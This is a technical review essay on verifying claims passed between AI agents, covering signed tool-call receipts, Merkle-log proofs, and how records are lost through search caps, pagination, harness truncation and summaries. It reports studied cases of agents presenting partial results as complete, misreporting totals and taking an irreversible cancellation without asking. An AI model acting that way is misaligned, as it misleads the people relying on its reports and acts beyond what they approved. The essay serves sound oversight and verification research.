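How much a logged result can be trusted depends on which process runs the call. The signer marks the result as self-reported if the agent's own process runs the call and reports what happened, and as attested if a separate program runs it and reports over its own authenticated connection. The signer sets this mark in a field that the agent can't fill in. An ordinary harness that runs in the same process as the agent therefore produces only self-reported results, even if it signs them.

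The receiver needs to confirm that a record is in the log without downloading the whole log. PCM does this with a Merkle tree, the structure behind the public logs of website certificates. The signer hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. It signs the root together with the number of records. For four records with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

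$$R = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

To show that the third record is in the log, the sender supplies the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$. The receiver hashes the record, combines the hashes in the order used to compute the root and compares the result with the signed root. Any change to the record would give a different root. An inclusion proof for a log of $n$ records needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes, so 15 are enough for 24,000 records.

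The log also keeps the arguments of tool calls private. As in Zhu and Chang's receipts, it stores only a fingerprint of the arguments, mixed with a fresh secret number that the signer gives only to the agent. The agent can later choose which calls' arguments to reveal. For example, an upstream agent could show the dates in its ledger query without revealing the supplier names in its sanctions searches.

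For each claim in a message, the receiver's software returns one of three values. A claim is *proven* if the evidence is valid and an attested record shows what the claim states. It is *unproven* if there is no evidence, if the only matching record is self-reported, or if the evidence shows less than the claim states. It is *failed* if the claim is malformed, the evidence is invalid or the supplied records don't support it. If any claim fails, the receiver rejects the whole message. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven". That name is slightly risky in a payments system, because Ghosh means that the receiver should treat the unproven part only as the sender's word.

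### The claim that a host was reached

PCM's current version supports four types of claim: that a test suite passed, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a host, and that it wrote a file. Reaching a host, which means connecting to a named server, comes closest to accessing a data source. Suppose the upstream agent claims that it reached `ledger.example.com` and attaches the record of a web request. The receiver's software goes through these steps:

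1. It checks that a signer it trusts signed the message, and that the agent's own signer also signed the root of the log.
2. It hashes each record and checks the inclusion proof.
3. It confirms that the records come from this agent's own run, since genuine records from another run prove nothing about this one.
4. It checks the revealed arguments against the fingerprint in the log.
5. It looks up the tool's name in a fixed list to confirm that the tool makes web requests.
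6. It compares the host in the request with the host in the claim. If common programs could read the address in different ways, the claim stays unproven.
7. It checks that the result is attested and that the call succeeded.

An attested record from a network monitor can replace the web request. The result depends on the evidence that the agent attaches:

| Evidence for "reached `ledger.example.com`" | Result |
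|---|---|
| None | unproven |
| The agent's own report of a successful request | unproven |
| A network monitor's record of an attempt to connect | unproven |
| A network monitor's record of at least one connection | proven |
| An attested record of a successful request | proven |
| Only an attested record of a request that ended in an error | failed |
| Records that don't mention the host | failed |

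The second-to-last row causes some false alarms. A server that answers "page not found" was reached, but PCM's log records only that the call failed. In Ghosh's benchmark, the receiver rejected two honest messages for this reason.

If the supplier register accepted a connection and then timed out without returning data, "reached the register" would still be proven, because a network monitor would have recorded the connection. The payments check needs a claim about the data returned, such as "the ledger query for these dates returned 500 payments". That claim is not among the four types, so someone would have to define it and write exact rules for when it is proven, unproven or failed.

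### How PCM performed on false messages

Plain A2A accepted all 712 false messages in Ghosh's benchmark. A receiver using PCM rejected 626 of them, accepted 76 as unproven and accepted 10 outright. All 10 cited a real event that a later event had undone. Ghosh also modelled what six deployed protocols let a receiver check, and the models accepted between 504 and 712 of the false messages. The table compares PCM with three of the six. RFC 9421 is a standard for signing web requests, SCITT is a standard for proving that a signed statement is in a log, and AP2 carries signed permission for purchases.

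| Class of false message | Number | RFC 9421 accepted | SCITT accepted | AP2 accepted | PCM accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an event | 192 | 192 | 182 | 146 | 0 |
| Altered or misused evidence | 265 | 265 | 113 | 208 | 0 |
| Missing or exceeded authority | 90 | 90 | 90 | 21 | 0 |
| Repeated or misdirected message | 50 | 20 | 50 | 36 | 0 |
| Misleading encoding or message form | 105 | 105 | 105 | 83 | 0 |
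| Genuine but outdated evidence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 712 | 682 | 550 | 504 | 10 |

Each of the older protocols does what it was designed to do. SCITT catches more than half of the messages with bad evidence, and AP2 catches most of those with bad authority. But even combined with RFC 9421, they still accept 365 false messages, because none of the three has a rule about which record supports which claim. PCM adds such a rule, and the comparison seems to show mainly that this rule was needed, since more signatures on the same statement would not have helped.

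The size of PCM's lead deserves less weight. Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the classes of false message and modelled the competitors from their specifications, without running their software. After PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages in the first run, Ghosh fixed three faults and extended the test set. The final result is good evidence that PCM now meets its specification, but weaker evidence of how it would handle false messages that nobody has thought of yet.

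Ghosh had also set four targets in advance, and PCM missed two. It accepted at least one false message when the target was none, and it proved 97.4% of honest claims with proper evidence when the target was at least 99%. It met the other two targets. It classified all 72 claims with only self-reported evidence as unproven, and two separately written verification programs agreed on every message.

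The proof adds little computing overhead. A message with one claim about a host is about 4.2 KB, roughly nine times the size of the same message without proof, and a receiver can check it in about a millisecond. The sender waits about a second for the signer to sign a new root. The larger burden is probably organisational, because the upstream company has to set up a signer and send its important tool calls through a separate program.

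### What a valid receipt leaves open

A receipt shows that a call took place, but not that the agent asked the right question. In an experiment in Gurram's study, the harness replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as another city or a date 180 days away. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where the altered run had executed at least one call and none had failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Overall, 286 answers changed from right to wrong, and in 157 of these cases the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. A receipt system would have issued valid receipts for the altered calls too. A downstream agent should therefore compare the arguments with what it expected, such as the first and last day of the quarter. If it has only the hash of the query,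 it can compare that with the hash of the query it expected, provided that both sides write queries in exactly the same form.

It also has to identify the right source. *Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes between what software can derive from records and what people have to define. Software can check that one record refers to another, or that a conclusion follows from a written rule, but it can't establish from the records alone that a user account in one log and an agent in another are the same party. In the payments example, someone has to state in advance that a certain address and key belong to the company's live ledger and not to a test copy. Software can then do the check mechanically, though different programs may still get different results. Mih reports a trial in which two independently written implementations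 agreed on only a minority of the shared test cases, partly because of a condition that neither side had stated.

A tool that returns false data still produces a valid receipt, as Basu points out, and so does a ledger that returns only 500 of 2,400 payments. A receipt also doesn't show that the model used the output. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify the tool call and passage behind each sentence of its answer, and to label the sentence as a quotation, summary or inference. Software can easily confirm that the named call exists, but whether the passage supports the sentence is often a matter of judgement.

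A valid signature and a log entry do not prove that a message was delivered. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) built a verifier for disputes between organisations that share no live systems. It accepts a bundle of evidence only if every check required by the chosen policy succeeds, and it rejected all 17 faulty cases in one of their tests. They caution that even in an accepted bundle, only a receipt signed by the receiver supports the claim that it received the message.

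By the same reasoning, the best evidence that someone queried the ledger would be a signature from the ledger's own server, which handled the query. Ghosh describes such a system, Notarized Agents, in which the service an agent calls signs the receipt. The drawback is that every data source has to support it, whereas PCM needs no cooperation from the source.

PCM instead requires trust in the signer. Whoever holds the signer's key can create a valid record of a call that never took place. If the upstream company runs the signer, a downstream agent at another company must trust that company rather than its agent. This helps if the upstream model hallucinates or follows an attacker's instructions, but not if the company is dishonest. Outside witnesses can help a little by signing the log's root only if the log is consistent with what they saw before. This makes old records hard to rewrite,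 but the witnesses can't tell whether a new record was true when the signer added it.

The sender also chooses which records to disclose, so PCM can show that the upstream agent ran a certain query, but not that it ran no other. This matters for compliance because a message reporting "no violation found" could omit an earlier query that did find one. NabaOS can detect such omissions because its harness holds a receipt for every call in the session. Ghosh plans a similar feature for PCM. The signer would state which record was the agent's latest when it sent the message, and the agent would have to supply every record from the cited call up to that point, at about 1 KB each. Records from before the cited call would still be optional unless the receiver required the series to begin at the start of the check.

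### Checking an agent that supplies no receipts

Many upstream agents will supply no receipts, especially if they belong to another company and follow A2A's principle of opaque execution. The downstream agent can then only compare the report with the outside world. Basu proposes five checks for this case: testing whether the output has the expected form, fetching the cited sources again, repeating calculations, looking for impossible dates, and comparing important facts with an independent source.

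Re-fetching is the most direct of these checks. In Basu's tests it caught 78.4% of invented web addresses, and the checks together added 200 to 500 milliseconds. A real page may fail the check because it has changed or blocks the request, and an invented address may pass because it happens to exist. For the payments check, the downstream agent could query the ledger for the number of payments in the quarter, or fetch a few of the payments that the report mentions. Both require access to the ledger, which the company may have deliberately withheld when it divided the work between two agents.

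Replay means running a step again and comparing the results. It works well when the same input always gives the same output. Gurram replayed 10,396 stored results from simulated tools and reproduced every one, apart from the current dates in weather forecasts. Gurram had to leave out the simulated calendar because several runs were changing it at the same time. A live ledger is more like the calendar, since staff may correct or add payments after the check, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the upstream agent invented anything. The comparison with the rules is easier to replay if the upstream agent used a script. If a model read the payments and judged them directly, a second run may give a different answer for the same payments.

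Neither method shows that the upstream agent accessed the ledger. The upstream agent may have taken correct figures from an old report, and a downstream agent that finds the same figures in the ledger couldn't tell the difference. This often won't matter for releasing funds, because the downstream agent has now confirmed those figures itself. It does matter for the payments the downstream agent didn't look up, because it still has only the upstream agent's word for those.

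## How records go missing before the upstream agent reads them

A valid receipt for the ledger query would correctly record that 500 payments were received, even though another 1,900 matched the query. A receipt can't show retrieval completeness, which is whether a query delivered every record that matched it, because the harness can only count the records it receives.

### The path from the ledger to the downstream agent

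Payments can drop out at seven points on the way.

| Point of loss | How payments could go missing | Where the missing information may still exist |
|---|---|---|
| Permission filter | The agent's database account can see only some departments | The database, through an account with wider access |
| Search cap | The server stops after 500 matches | The server, if it counts all matches |
| Pages | The server sends 500 payments at a time, and the agent never requests the next page | The server, which can send the next page |
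| Code that words the result | The text reads "Found 500 payments" and omits the limit | The server's source code |
| Cut by the harness | The harness shortens a long result before the model reads it | The harness, if it keeps the full result |
| Dropped history | The harness removes old results to make room for new ones | The harness's log |
| Handover | The upstream agent's report leaves out what it didn't check | The upstream agent's own records |

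In the payments example, the loss happens at the ledger's server, through a search cap or a page limit. The agent received exactly the first 500 payments, which suggests a limit on the number of records. A permission filter would probably leave gaps throughout the payment numbers, and a cut by length would usually end in the middle of a payment. If the server uses pages, the agent could get the rest with four more requests. If it has a fixed cap, the agent would have to split the query into shorter periods. Payments average about 185 a week, so 13 weekly queries would probably be enough.

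Records can also be lost at more than one step. Suppose 500 payments take 120 characters each, or 60,000 in total. If the harness keeps only the first 6,000 characters, the model receives about 50 payments, while a receipt for the raw output still records 500. The receipt shows this second loss only if the harness also records what it passed to the model.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that many tools return a first page or a capped result without indicating what they left out. A stronger model can correct a misreading of the result, but it can't supply a total the tool didn't return.

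Losses from permission filters are the hardest to notice. In a pilot test in *FactGate* (2026), agents counted the rows in a small table of expenses and then listed them all. In one arm, they used a database account that could read only one department's rows. Under such a filter, the database counts only the rows the account can read, so the count and the list agree even if the company has ten other departments. The filter may be proper, but a downstream agent needs to know which account the upstream agent used, or get the total from an account with wider access.

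### Search caps and pages

Capable models still occasionally miss records because a search tool caps its results. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks, and the best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7%. Many of the search tools return at most five results, a limit mentioned in their descriptions. In one recorded failure, a search returned five calendar events and the model assumed there were no others. The cap had made some tasks impossible for any model, such as finding the person with the fewest tasks on a board of 300, so Styles and Miller raised it to 200 for that search.

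Agents behave very differently depending on where a tool discloses its limit. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take an irreversible action on one record, such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. Two reservations matched, so the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The table shows how often agents acted without asking. The newer models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

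| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One record, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record, with a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the total was shown, the newer models opened the second record in every run. When nothing indicated a second match, they acted about as often as they did with a single match. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up differs between one match and two, it must act equally often in both cases before it asks a question. Choosing one record is a different task from checking all of them, but in both the missing fact is how many records there are. If a ledger returned "500 of 2,400" with each result, a current model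 would probably fetch the rest. A sentence in the tool's manual would be much less reliable.

Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) seem to contradict this in *Agents Don't Paginate*, a study of real logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as code hosts and project trackers. When a response was too long and the software delivered only the first part, no agent ever requested the second. They observed this in one deployment and could not confirm it elsewhere. The agents may have stopped at the first part partly because coding agents often need only one file. In their offline benchmark, the right file was among the first ten results in 86% of the tasks where the search found it at all. An agent can therefore do well at coding without requesting more results, but a compliance check needs every payment.

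### The tool that found 20 of 4,772 documents

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) uses the term "formatter" for the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text a model reads. The study grew out of an AI research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search an archive of 17,807 documents. One of the assistant's tools searches by date and fetches at most 20 documents. For the year 1920, the archive held 4,772 matches, but the formatter's output began "Found 20 document(s)". The agent could see neither the database nor the code, so it had no way to learn of the other 4,752. The same could happen for 90 different years.

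Jeffries found three other kinds of fault in the same system:

- A search within a document covered only the first million characters of each field, but reported a miss with the words "Searched the FULL text". In 7 of the 14 documents with longer transcripts, at least one word first appeared after that point.
- A draft of one tool presented an estimated page number as exact. A code review caught this before release.
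- Documents and page scans had separate numbering, but nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item. An agent once cited a document number as a scan, which produced a working reference to the wrong item.

To measure the effect of the wording alone, Jeffries took 40 real tool results and wrote two versions of each. The clear version stated the limit, total, uncertainty or numbering system, and the incomplete version left it out. For 1920, the clear version began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every version five times, for 1,200 runs in total. Jeffries used eight of the cases to adjust the grading instructions and took the main results from the other 32. Two models graded each answer against a list of claims that the evidence could not support. They agreed on 96% of answers, and a person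 decided the rest.

| What the incomplete wording left out | Unsupported claims, incomplete wording | Unsupported claims, clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many records matched | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system a number belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The 62% is lower partly because the graders accepted "the search found 20 documents" and objected only to claims about the whole archive. They would also have accepted "I found 500 payments, all compliant" from an upstream agent, although a downstream agent could easily mistake 500 for the total number of payments.

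Clear wording barely helped with the identifiers. The user asked for a scan number, which the tool's output did not contain. The clear version marked the document's number with the prefix "doc:", but most answers still presented it, or part of a web link, as the scan number. Only 7 of 120 said the scan number was missing. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the distinction, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number belongs. The payments check has the same risk if the ledger and the supplier register number suppliers separately. Looking up ledger supplier 318 in the register might return a different, approved firm, and the upstream agent would pass the payment.

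The experiment can't show how common such faults are, because Jeffries built the cases from known failures. The agents also had only one tool result, whereas a deployed agent could search again. The clear wording sometimes included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word is absent, so the stated facts may not account for the whole improvement.

Jeffries found this kind of fault in two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, by giving a coding agent a short prompt to compare each formatter with the code behind it. In OpenClaw, a tool searched only a window of recent messages and reported anything older as "not found". In a compliance check, "not found" would look like a clean result. This audit needs the source code, so a downstream agent at another company would have to rely on the upstream company to run it.

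### Why a second model accepted the false answers

A downstream agent could ask for the tool's output and compare the upstream agent's report with it. Jeffries tested this kind of check too. For the three faults that clear wording helped with, three models judged whether the tool's output supported each of 30 false answers, such as that the archive holds exactly 20 documents from 1920. They accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments with the incomplete wording and rejected them in all 90 with the clear wording. For the identifiers, they accepted 18 of 30 with the incomplete wording and 14 of 30 with the clear wording.

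Accepting the answers was defensible, since "Found 20 document(s)" does seem to support a total of 20. So Jeffries ran a control with 46 false answers that agents had actually written about how much a tool had searched or how many records matched. Two models judged each answer, and Jeffries varied the question and the evidence. The table shows how often the models accepted the false answers.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
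|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A verifier needs both the missing facts and the right question. Suppose the downstream agent has the ledger's output and knows from the accounts department that the company made 2,400 payments. If it is asked only whether the output supports "PASS", it may still accept the verdict. All 46 answers in the control were false, however, so the control doesn't show how often a verifier with the extra facts would reject a true answer.

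### Kinds of silent failure

Caps and misleading totals are examples of what Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) call silent failures in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*. In these failures, the tool call appears to succeed, but the information it returns is not good enough for the task, and nothing alerts the agent or the user. The researchers audited 15 biology databases and tools through ToolUniverse, which gives AI agents access to scientific tools. They reviewed 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. The table lists the main kinds, with an invented equivalent for the payments check.

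| Kind of failure | Occurrences | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data or fields | 38 | The ledger omits who approved a payment |
| Problems with search, filtering or ranking | 20 | A search by name misses a supplier's subsidiary |
| A function is missing altogether | 8 | The register can't show who was approved on a past date |
| Mismatched or ambiguous data | 6 | Amounts arrive without a currency |
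| The agent misreads the output | 5 | The agent takes the first page for the whole quarter |
| Poor error handling or false success | 4 | The register's timeout arrives as an empty list |

Of the failures, 52 began in a database's programming interface (API) and another 25 in the wrapper, the code that adapts that interface for agents. One wrapper returned at most 1,000 records from a database of more than 61,000. A better model would have been unlikely to notice most of these failures. In one case, the agent itself misread a page of results from a European register of clinical trials as complete.

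The proportions are only a rough guide. A model proposed the suspected failures by comparing documentation, websites and code, so it was more likely to find problems there than in the agent's reasoning. Singh and colleagues also observed that the agent usually reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often did not mention that results might be incomplete.

### Cuts by the harness

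Even if the server returns everything, the harness may shorten it before the agent reads it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this in their own agent, which looks for the cause of computer faults in detailed Linux logs. In 720 runs, the harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, even though the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

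The harness kept the start of each long result and deleted the rest. The results were in JSON, a text format, and always listed their fields in the same order, so the cut kept removing the same fields. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls and another in 99.3%. Such a cut could defeat the simplest protection against a search cap, which is to report the total number of matching records. If the ledger's server writes the total of 2,400 after the list of payments, the cut deletes the only number showing that the list is incomplete. The server should therefore write the total first.

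Two of the seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues examined also cut tool output by position. langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents removes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters.

The agent's accuracy followed the same pattern as the cuts. It identified 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the list that usually survived, and 0 to 24 of 60 when it was in the other list. But when Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness, they also added two analysis tools, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the cuts. They therefore ran a controlled experiment in which they put one defect back at a time. The figures for calls and computations are medians over 15 runs:

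| Harness | Correct answers | Tool calls | Computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 |
| With the cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 |
| With the cut and the fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 |

Sehgal and colleagues predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because the cut would then delete the faulty process from every listing. The cut did delete it, but the agent still found the process, which was the busiest in the log and appeared at the top of other tables. The first effect of the cut was therefore extra work, with up to 43% more tool calls and twice as many computations. Reversing the fields without cutting anything did not add this work.

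They suspect that accuracy suffers when the agent has no other way to reach the answer. In a replay of a real log where the cut deleted all 128 relevant records, the agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut. There were too few runs to settle the matter, and the three failures with the repaired harness had other causes. The evidence comes from one harness, one model and one kind of task, and it has not proved that the cuts caused the large gap in accuracy. Still, the danger seems real for a compliance check, because a single payment to a sanctioned firm may appear in one row of the ledger and nowhere else.

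### When the harness announces a cut

A harness that removes something can at least notify the model. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 published runs by coding agents with two open-weight models. Of 56,164 tool outputs, 518 contained a notice that the harness had shortened them. In 468 cases, the notice also gave advice, such as how to narrow the search. The agent's next action narrowed the search after 76.9% of the notices with advice, compared with 44.0% of the 50 without it. The advice wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. The data don't show whether the agents recovered what they had missed.

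Another approach is to keep the full output in a file. The harness in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) shows the model the beginning and end of a long result, with a notice that gives the full size and the file's location. Nothing is lost if the model opens the file, but *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) found that models often don't. Agents in that study were given a table of contents for a chemistry simulator's report and could read the sections they wanted. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about one in ten. Most of the time, the GPT models read a shorter file that they had asked the simulator to write. When the prompt named the report as the source to trust, the GPT models almost always opened it. A saved file with all 2,400 payments therefore gives a downstream agent no evidence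 that the upstream model read them. A log of which parts of the file the harness passed to the model would be much better evidence.

### Dropped history and the handover

A model may also lose payments it has already read. *COCOABENCH* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, describes a run in which the agent had to compare results from 47 papers on diabetes and weight-loss drugs. As the history outgrew the context window, the harness silently dropped the early findings. The agent noted that they were missing, fetched the same data again and never finished. The loss would be harder to spot in a search for violations, because if the harness dropped a violation the agent had found on the first page of payments, the remaining history would look like that of a quarter with no violations.

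The same confusion can arise when several agents share the work. In a separate set of runs, Sehgal and colleagues' system divided investigations among 554 workers, each with a limited number of steps. About half stopped at exactly the limit, and 98 passed on no results. The system treated these missing results as "nothing found". Suppose five workers are each assigned 480 payments, and one runs out of steps before it reports anything. If the other four find no violations, the combined report would show none, even though a fifth of the payments had no result. A simple remedy is for each worker's harness to automatically report how many payments the worker checked.

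Summaries cause further losses. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured a loss at handover in all six models it tested. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries and disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the original record. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) found that handover summaries tend to keep facts and lose the rules attached to them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how a summary can turn an instruction to stop into a caveat. For example, the upstream agent might write "No violations found in 500 payments. Do not release funds until rules 3 and 7 have been tested." After two summaries, this could become "No violations found, two rules pending", and the downstream agent would no longer know that it should wait.

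## How a full record set can be recorded, proved or estimated

If the upstream agent finds no violation in 500 payments, it can conclude that the quarter had none only if those were all the quarter's payments. Evidence that the set is complete can come from counts, marks that software attaches to partial results, cryptographic proofs or statistical estimates.

### When "none found" means "none exists"

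Database researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two ways of answering a question from a database. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that can't be derived from the database is treated as false, while under the open-world assumption it is treated as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits an airline's own timetable because the airline enters every flight it runs, so a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist. It doesn't suit a passenger's notes about flights, which may leave some out.

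Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, consider both assumptions too extreme. Under the open-world assumption a database can never answer "no", and under the closed-world assumption every gap turns into a fact. They survey ways to mark only parts of a database as complete. Their definition compares the actual database $K$ with an ideal one, $K^i$, that contains every true statement about the subject. For a query $\sigma$,

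$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\sigma(K)|}{|\sigma(K^i)|}$$

and the database is complete for that query if recall equals 1. In the payments example, the upstream agent had 500 of 2,400 payments, a recall of 20.8%. Two different gaps can lower this number. The ledger may lack payments that the company made, and the agent may lack payments that the ledger holds. Retrieval completeness concerns only the second gap.

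Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give two conditions for concluding that something doesn't exist. The evidence must be complete for its own scope, and that scope must contain everything the question asks about. Suppose the question is whether any payment last quarter went to a certain firm, and the agent found none:

| Payments the agent read | Complete for their own scope? | Cover the question? | Justified answer |
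|---|---|---|---|
| The first 500 search results | No | No | Unknown |
| Every payment by the head office | Yes | No | Unknown |
| All 2,400 payments | Yes | Yes | None exists |

Min and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction. They wrote pairs of questions with identical facts that differed only in the coverage of the evidence, and gave them to three small models. Without instructions about coverage, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly concluded "none exists" in 37% of the cases where the evidence left the question open, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%.

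After Min and colleagues explained the rule to Claude Haiku 4.5, it got both halves of a pair right 97.8% of the time when the text stated whether a list was complete, but only 10.6% of the time when it had to infer this from the kind of source, mostly because it mistook partial sources for complete ones. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt mainly replaced one kind of error with another. For Qwen3.5-9B, false "none exists" answers fell from 26.9% to 13.0%, but needless "unknown" answers rose from 13.2% to 30.6%.

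Current large models probably do better than these three, but a phrase such as "search results" still seems a poor way to warn a model that a list is partial. A ledger's server can easily supply numbers instead.

### Counts from the source and from elsewhere

The upstream agent had only the first of the five figures it could have had if the ledger's server and the company's bank had reported everything useful.

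| Figure | Value in the payments example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rows returned | 500 | Everything the server held back |
| Total matches | 2,400 | Payments outside the query's dates or the account's permissions |
| Truncation flag | true | How many payments are missing |
| Last page reached | 1 of 5 | Payments that shift between pages during the search |
| Control total | 2,400 payments worth $7.2 million, according to the bank | Errors that cancel out |

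Rows returned and total matches are the most useful pair, since the difference between them is the number of missing payments. Some services omit the total because counting every match can take longer than fetching the first page. A truncation flag takes less work to produce and shows that payments are missing, but not how many.

An agent that reads the ledger by page number can miss a payment. If someone deletes a payment from page 1 while the agent is reading it, every later payment moves up one place, and the agent never sees the one that moved from the top of page 2 to the bottom of page 1. The server can prevent this by serving all five pages from a fixed copy of the ledger.

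The first four figures come from the same query as the payments, so any mistake in the query affects both. If the agent had mistakenly asked for only July and August, the server could have correctly returned every payment from those months, reported a matching total and set the truncation flag to false, even though the September payments were missing.

A control total can reveal missing records because it comes from an independent source. Accountants total a batch of transactions from one record, total it again from a separate record, and look for the cause of any difference. Suppose the upstream agent's 500 payments total $1.4 million, while the bank's figures show 2,400 payments totaling $7.2 million. The agent's set is short by 1,900 payments and $5.8 million.

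It helps to compare both the number of payments and their total amount. If the agent loses one payment and reads another twice, the count is still 2,400, but the total changes unless the two amounts are equal. Accountants sometimes also add up a field whose sum has no meaning, such as the supplier numbers, to catch a payment that replaced another of the same amount. They call this sum a hash total, which is unrelated to cryptographic hashes.

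A difference doesn't prove that records are missing, because the two sources may count different things. A bank may combine several payments in one transfer, or process a payment dated 30 September in October. Razniewski and colleagues describe a similar comparison for knowledge bases. A program finds a sentence that mentions 218 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics and checks whether the database lists 218 winners. This works because it is clear who has won. They point out that no such total exists for a vague category like a person's hobbies. "Supplier payment" is fairly clear, but the company must still decide whether refunds and transfers between its own subsidiaries count.

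This evidence is easy to obtain, and a downstream agent can often get it directly. The company could let the agent request ledger totals without seeing individual payments. If the totals come through the upstream agent instead, they should be in a tool receipt, because a model can write any number in its own text.

Software should also make the comparison, since agents don't reliably look for missing facts. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed facts such as a payment's authorisation limit from otherwise true tool results. It tested ten models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without an audit tool that returned the missing facts on request. All ten carried out fewer prohibited actions when they had the tool, but they varied in how consistently they used it.

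### Marks that follow an incomplete result

A model can ignore the total even when the database returns it with the results. *No Trace, No Claim* (Zhang, 2026) describes a search for all the accounts that one account could reach in a network. The database returned a page of 100 rows out of 343, and correctly added `rows_total=343` and `truncated=true`. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 2024, ignored both fields and reported "100 reachable accounts". A program that compared this number with the page would have found no mistake, because the page did contain 100 accounts.

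Zhang's remedy is an "evidence contract" between the database and the agent. The database attaches a description to every result, covering where it came from, which version of the data it used, and whether it is complete or approximate. If a later step uses an incomplete result, its own output is marked incomplete too. In the payments check, this would work as follows:

1. The ledger returns 500 of 2,400 payments, and the software marks the result as incomplete.
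2. A script extracts the suppliers' names. The list of names inherits the mark.
3. The script compares the names with the sanctions list and finds no match. The number 0 inherits the mark.
4. The agent writes "no payment went to a sanctioned firm" and cites step 3. The verifier finds the mark and removes the claim.

The evidence would support the narrower claim that none of the 500 payments received went to a firm on that copy of the list. Zhang suggests that claims about a complete set or absence may need a certificate from the database.

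Zhang tested the mark on 15 constructed cases in which a model counted a truncated page. The verifier caught all 15 with the mark and none without it. The mark changed only three verdicts in the ordinary development tasks, because truncated results were uncommon there.

The main test covered 282 runs on a record of messages between college students. When the verifier only recorded its verdicts, the system gave 220 answers, of which 21 contained an unsupported claim. When it blocked unsupported claims, the system gave 199 answers, none of which contained one, and overall accuracy fell from 41.8% to 40.8%. The same verifier did the blocking and the counting, so the absence of unsupported claims mostly confirms that the software works as designed. Only about 55% of the 199 answers were correct. The contract doesn't prevent an agent from accurately reporting the result of the wrong query.

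Checking the claims adds only about 3 milliseconds. The bigger obstacle is that the ledger's owner must report completeness.

The mark also does not help when the agent leaves records it received out of its answer. In another test, Zhang deleted valid entries from correct lists. The verifier caught none of the 100 shortened lists, because it checked only that each remaining entry appeared in the evidence. An upstream agent that found four violations and reported three would pass this check.

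A stricter rule for what counts as read can help. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) had an AI judge review recorded runs of coding agents to find out whether the agents had used their stored memories. The judge could conclude that a memory had no influence only after reading every step in which the memory could have mattered. Software enforced this by counting a passage as read only if the judge's reading tool had returned it and it was still in the judge's context. Search excerpts did not count. If a required passage remained unread, the judge had to leave the question undetermined.

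Applied to payments, this rule would count a payment only if the harness had passed its row to the model and the row was still there when the model judged it. If a script makes the comparison, its count of processed rows serves the same purpose. Xu and colleagues note that their software confirms only what the judge read and leaves the interpretation to the judge.

### Proving that nothing is missing

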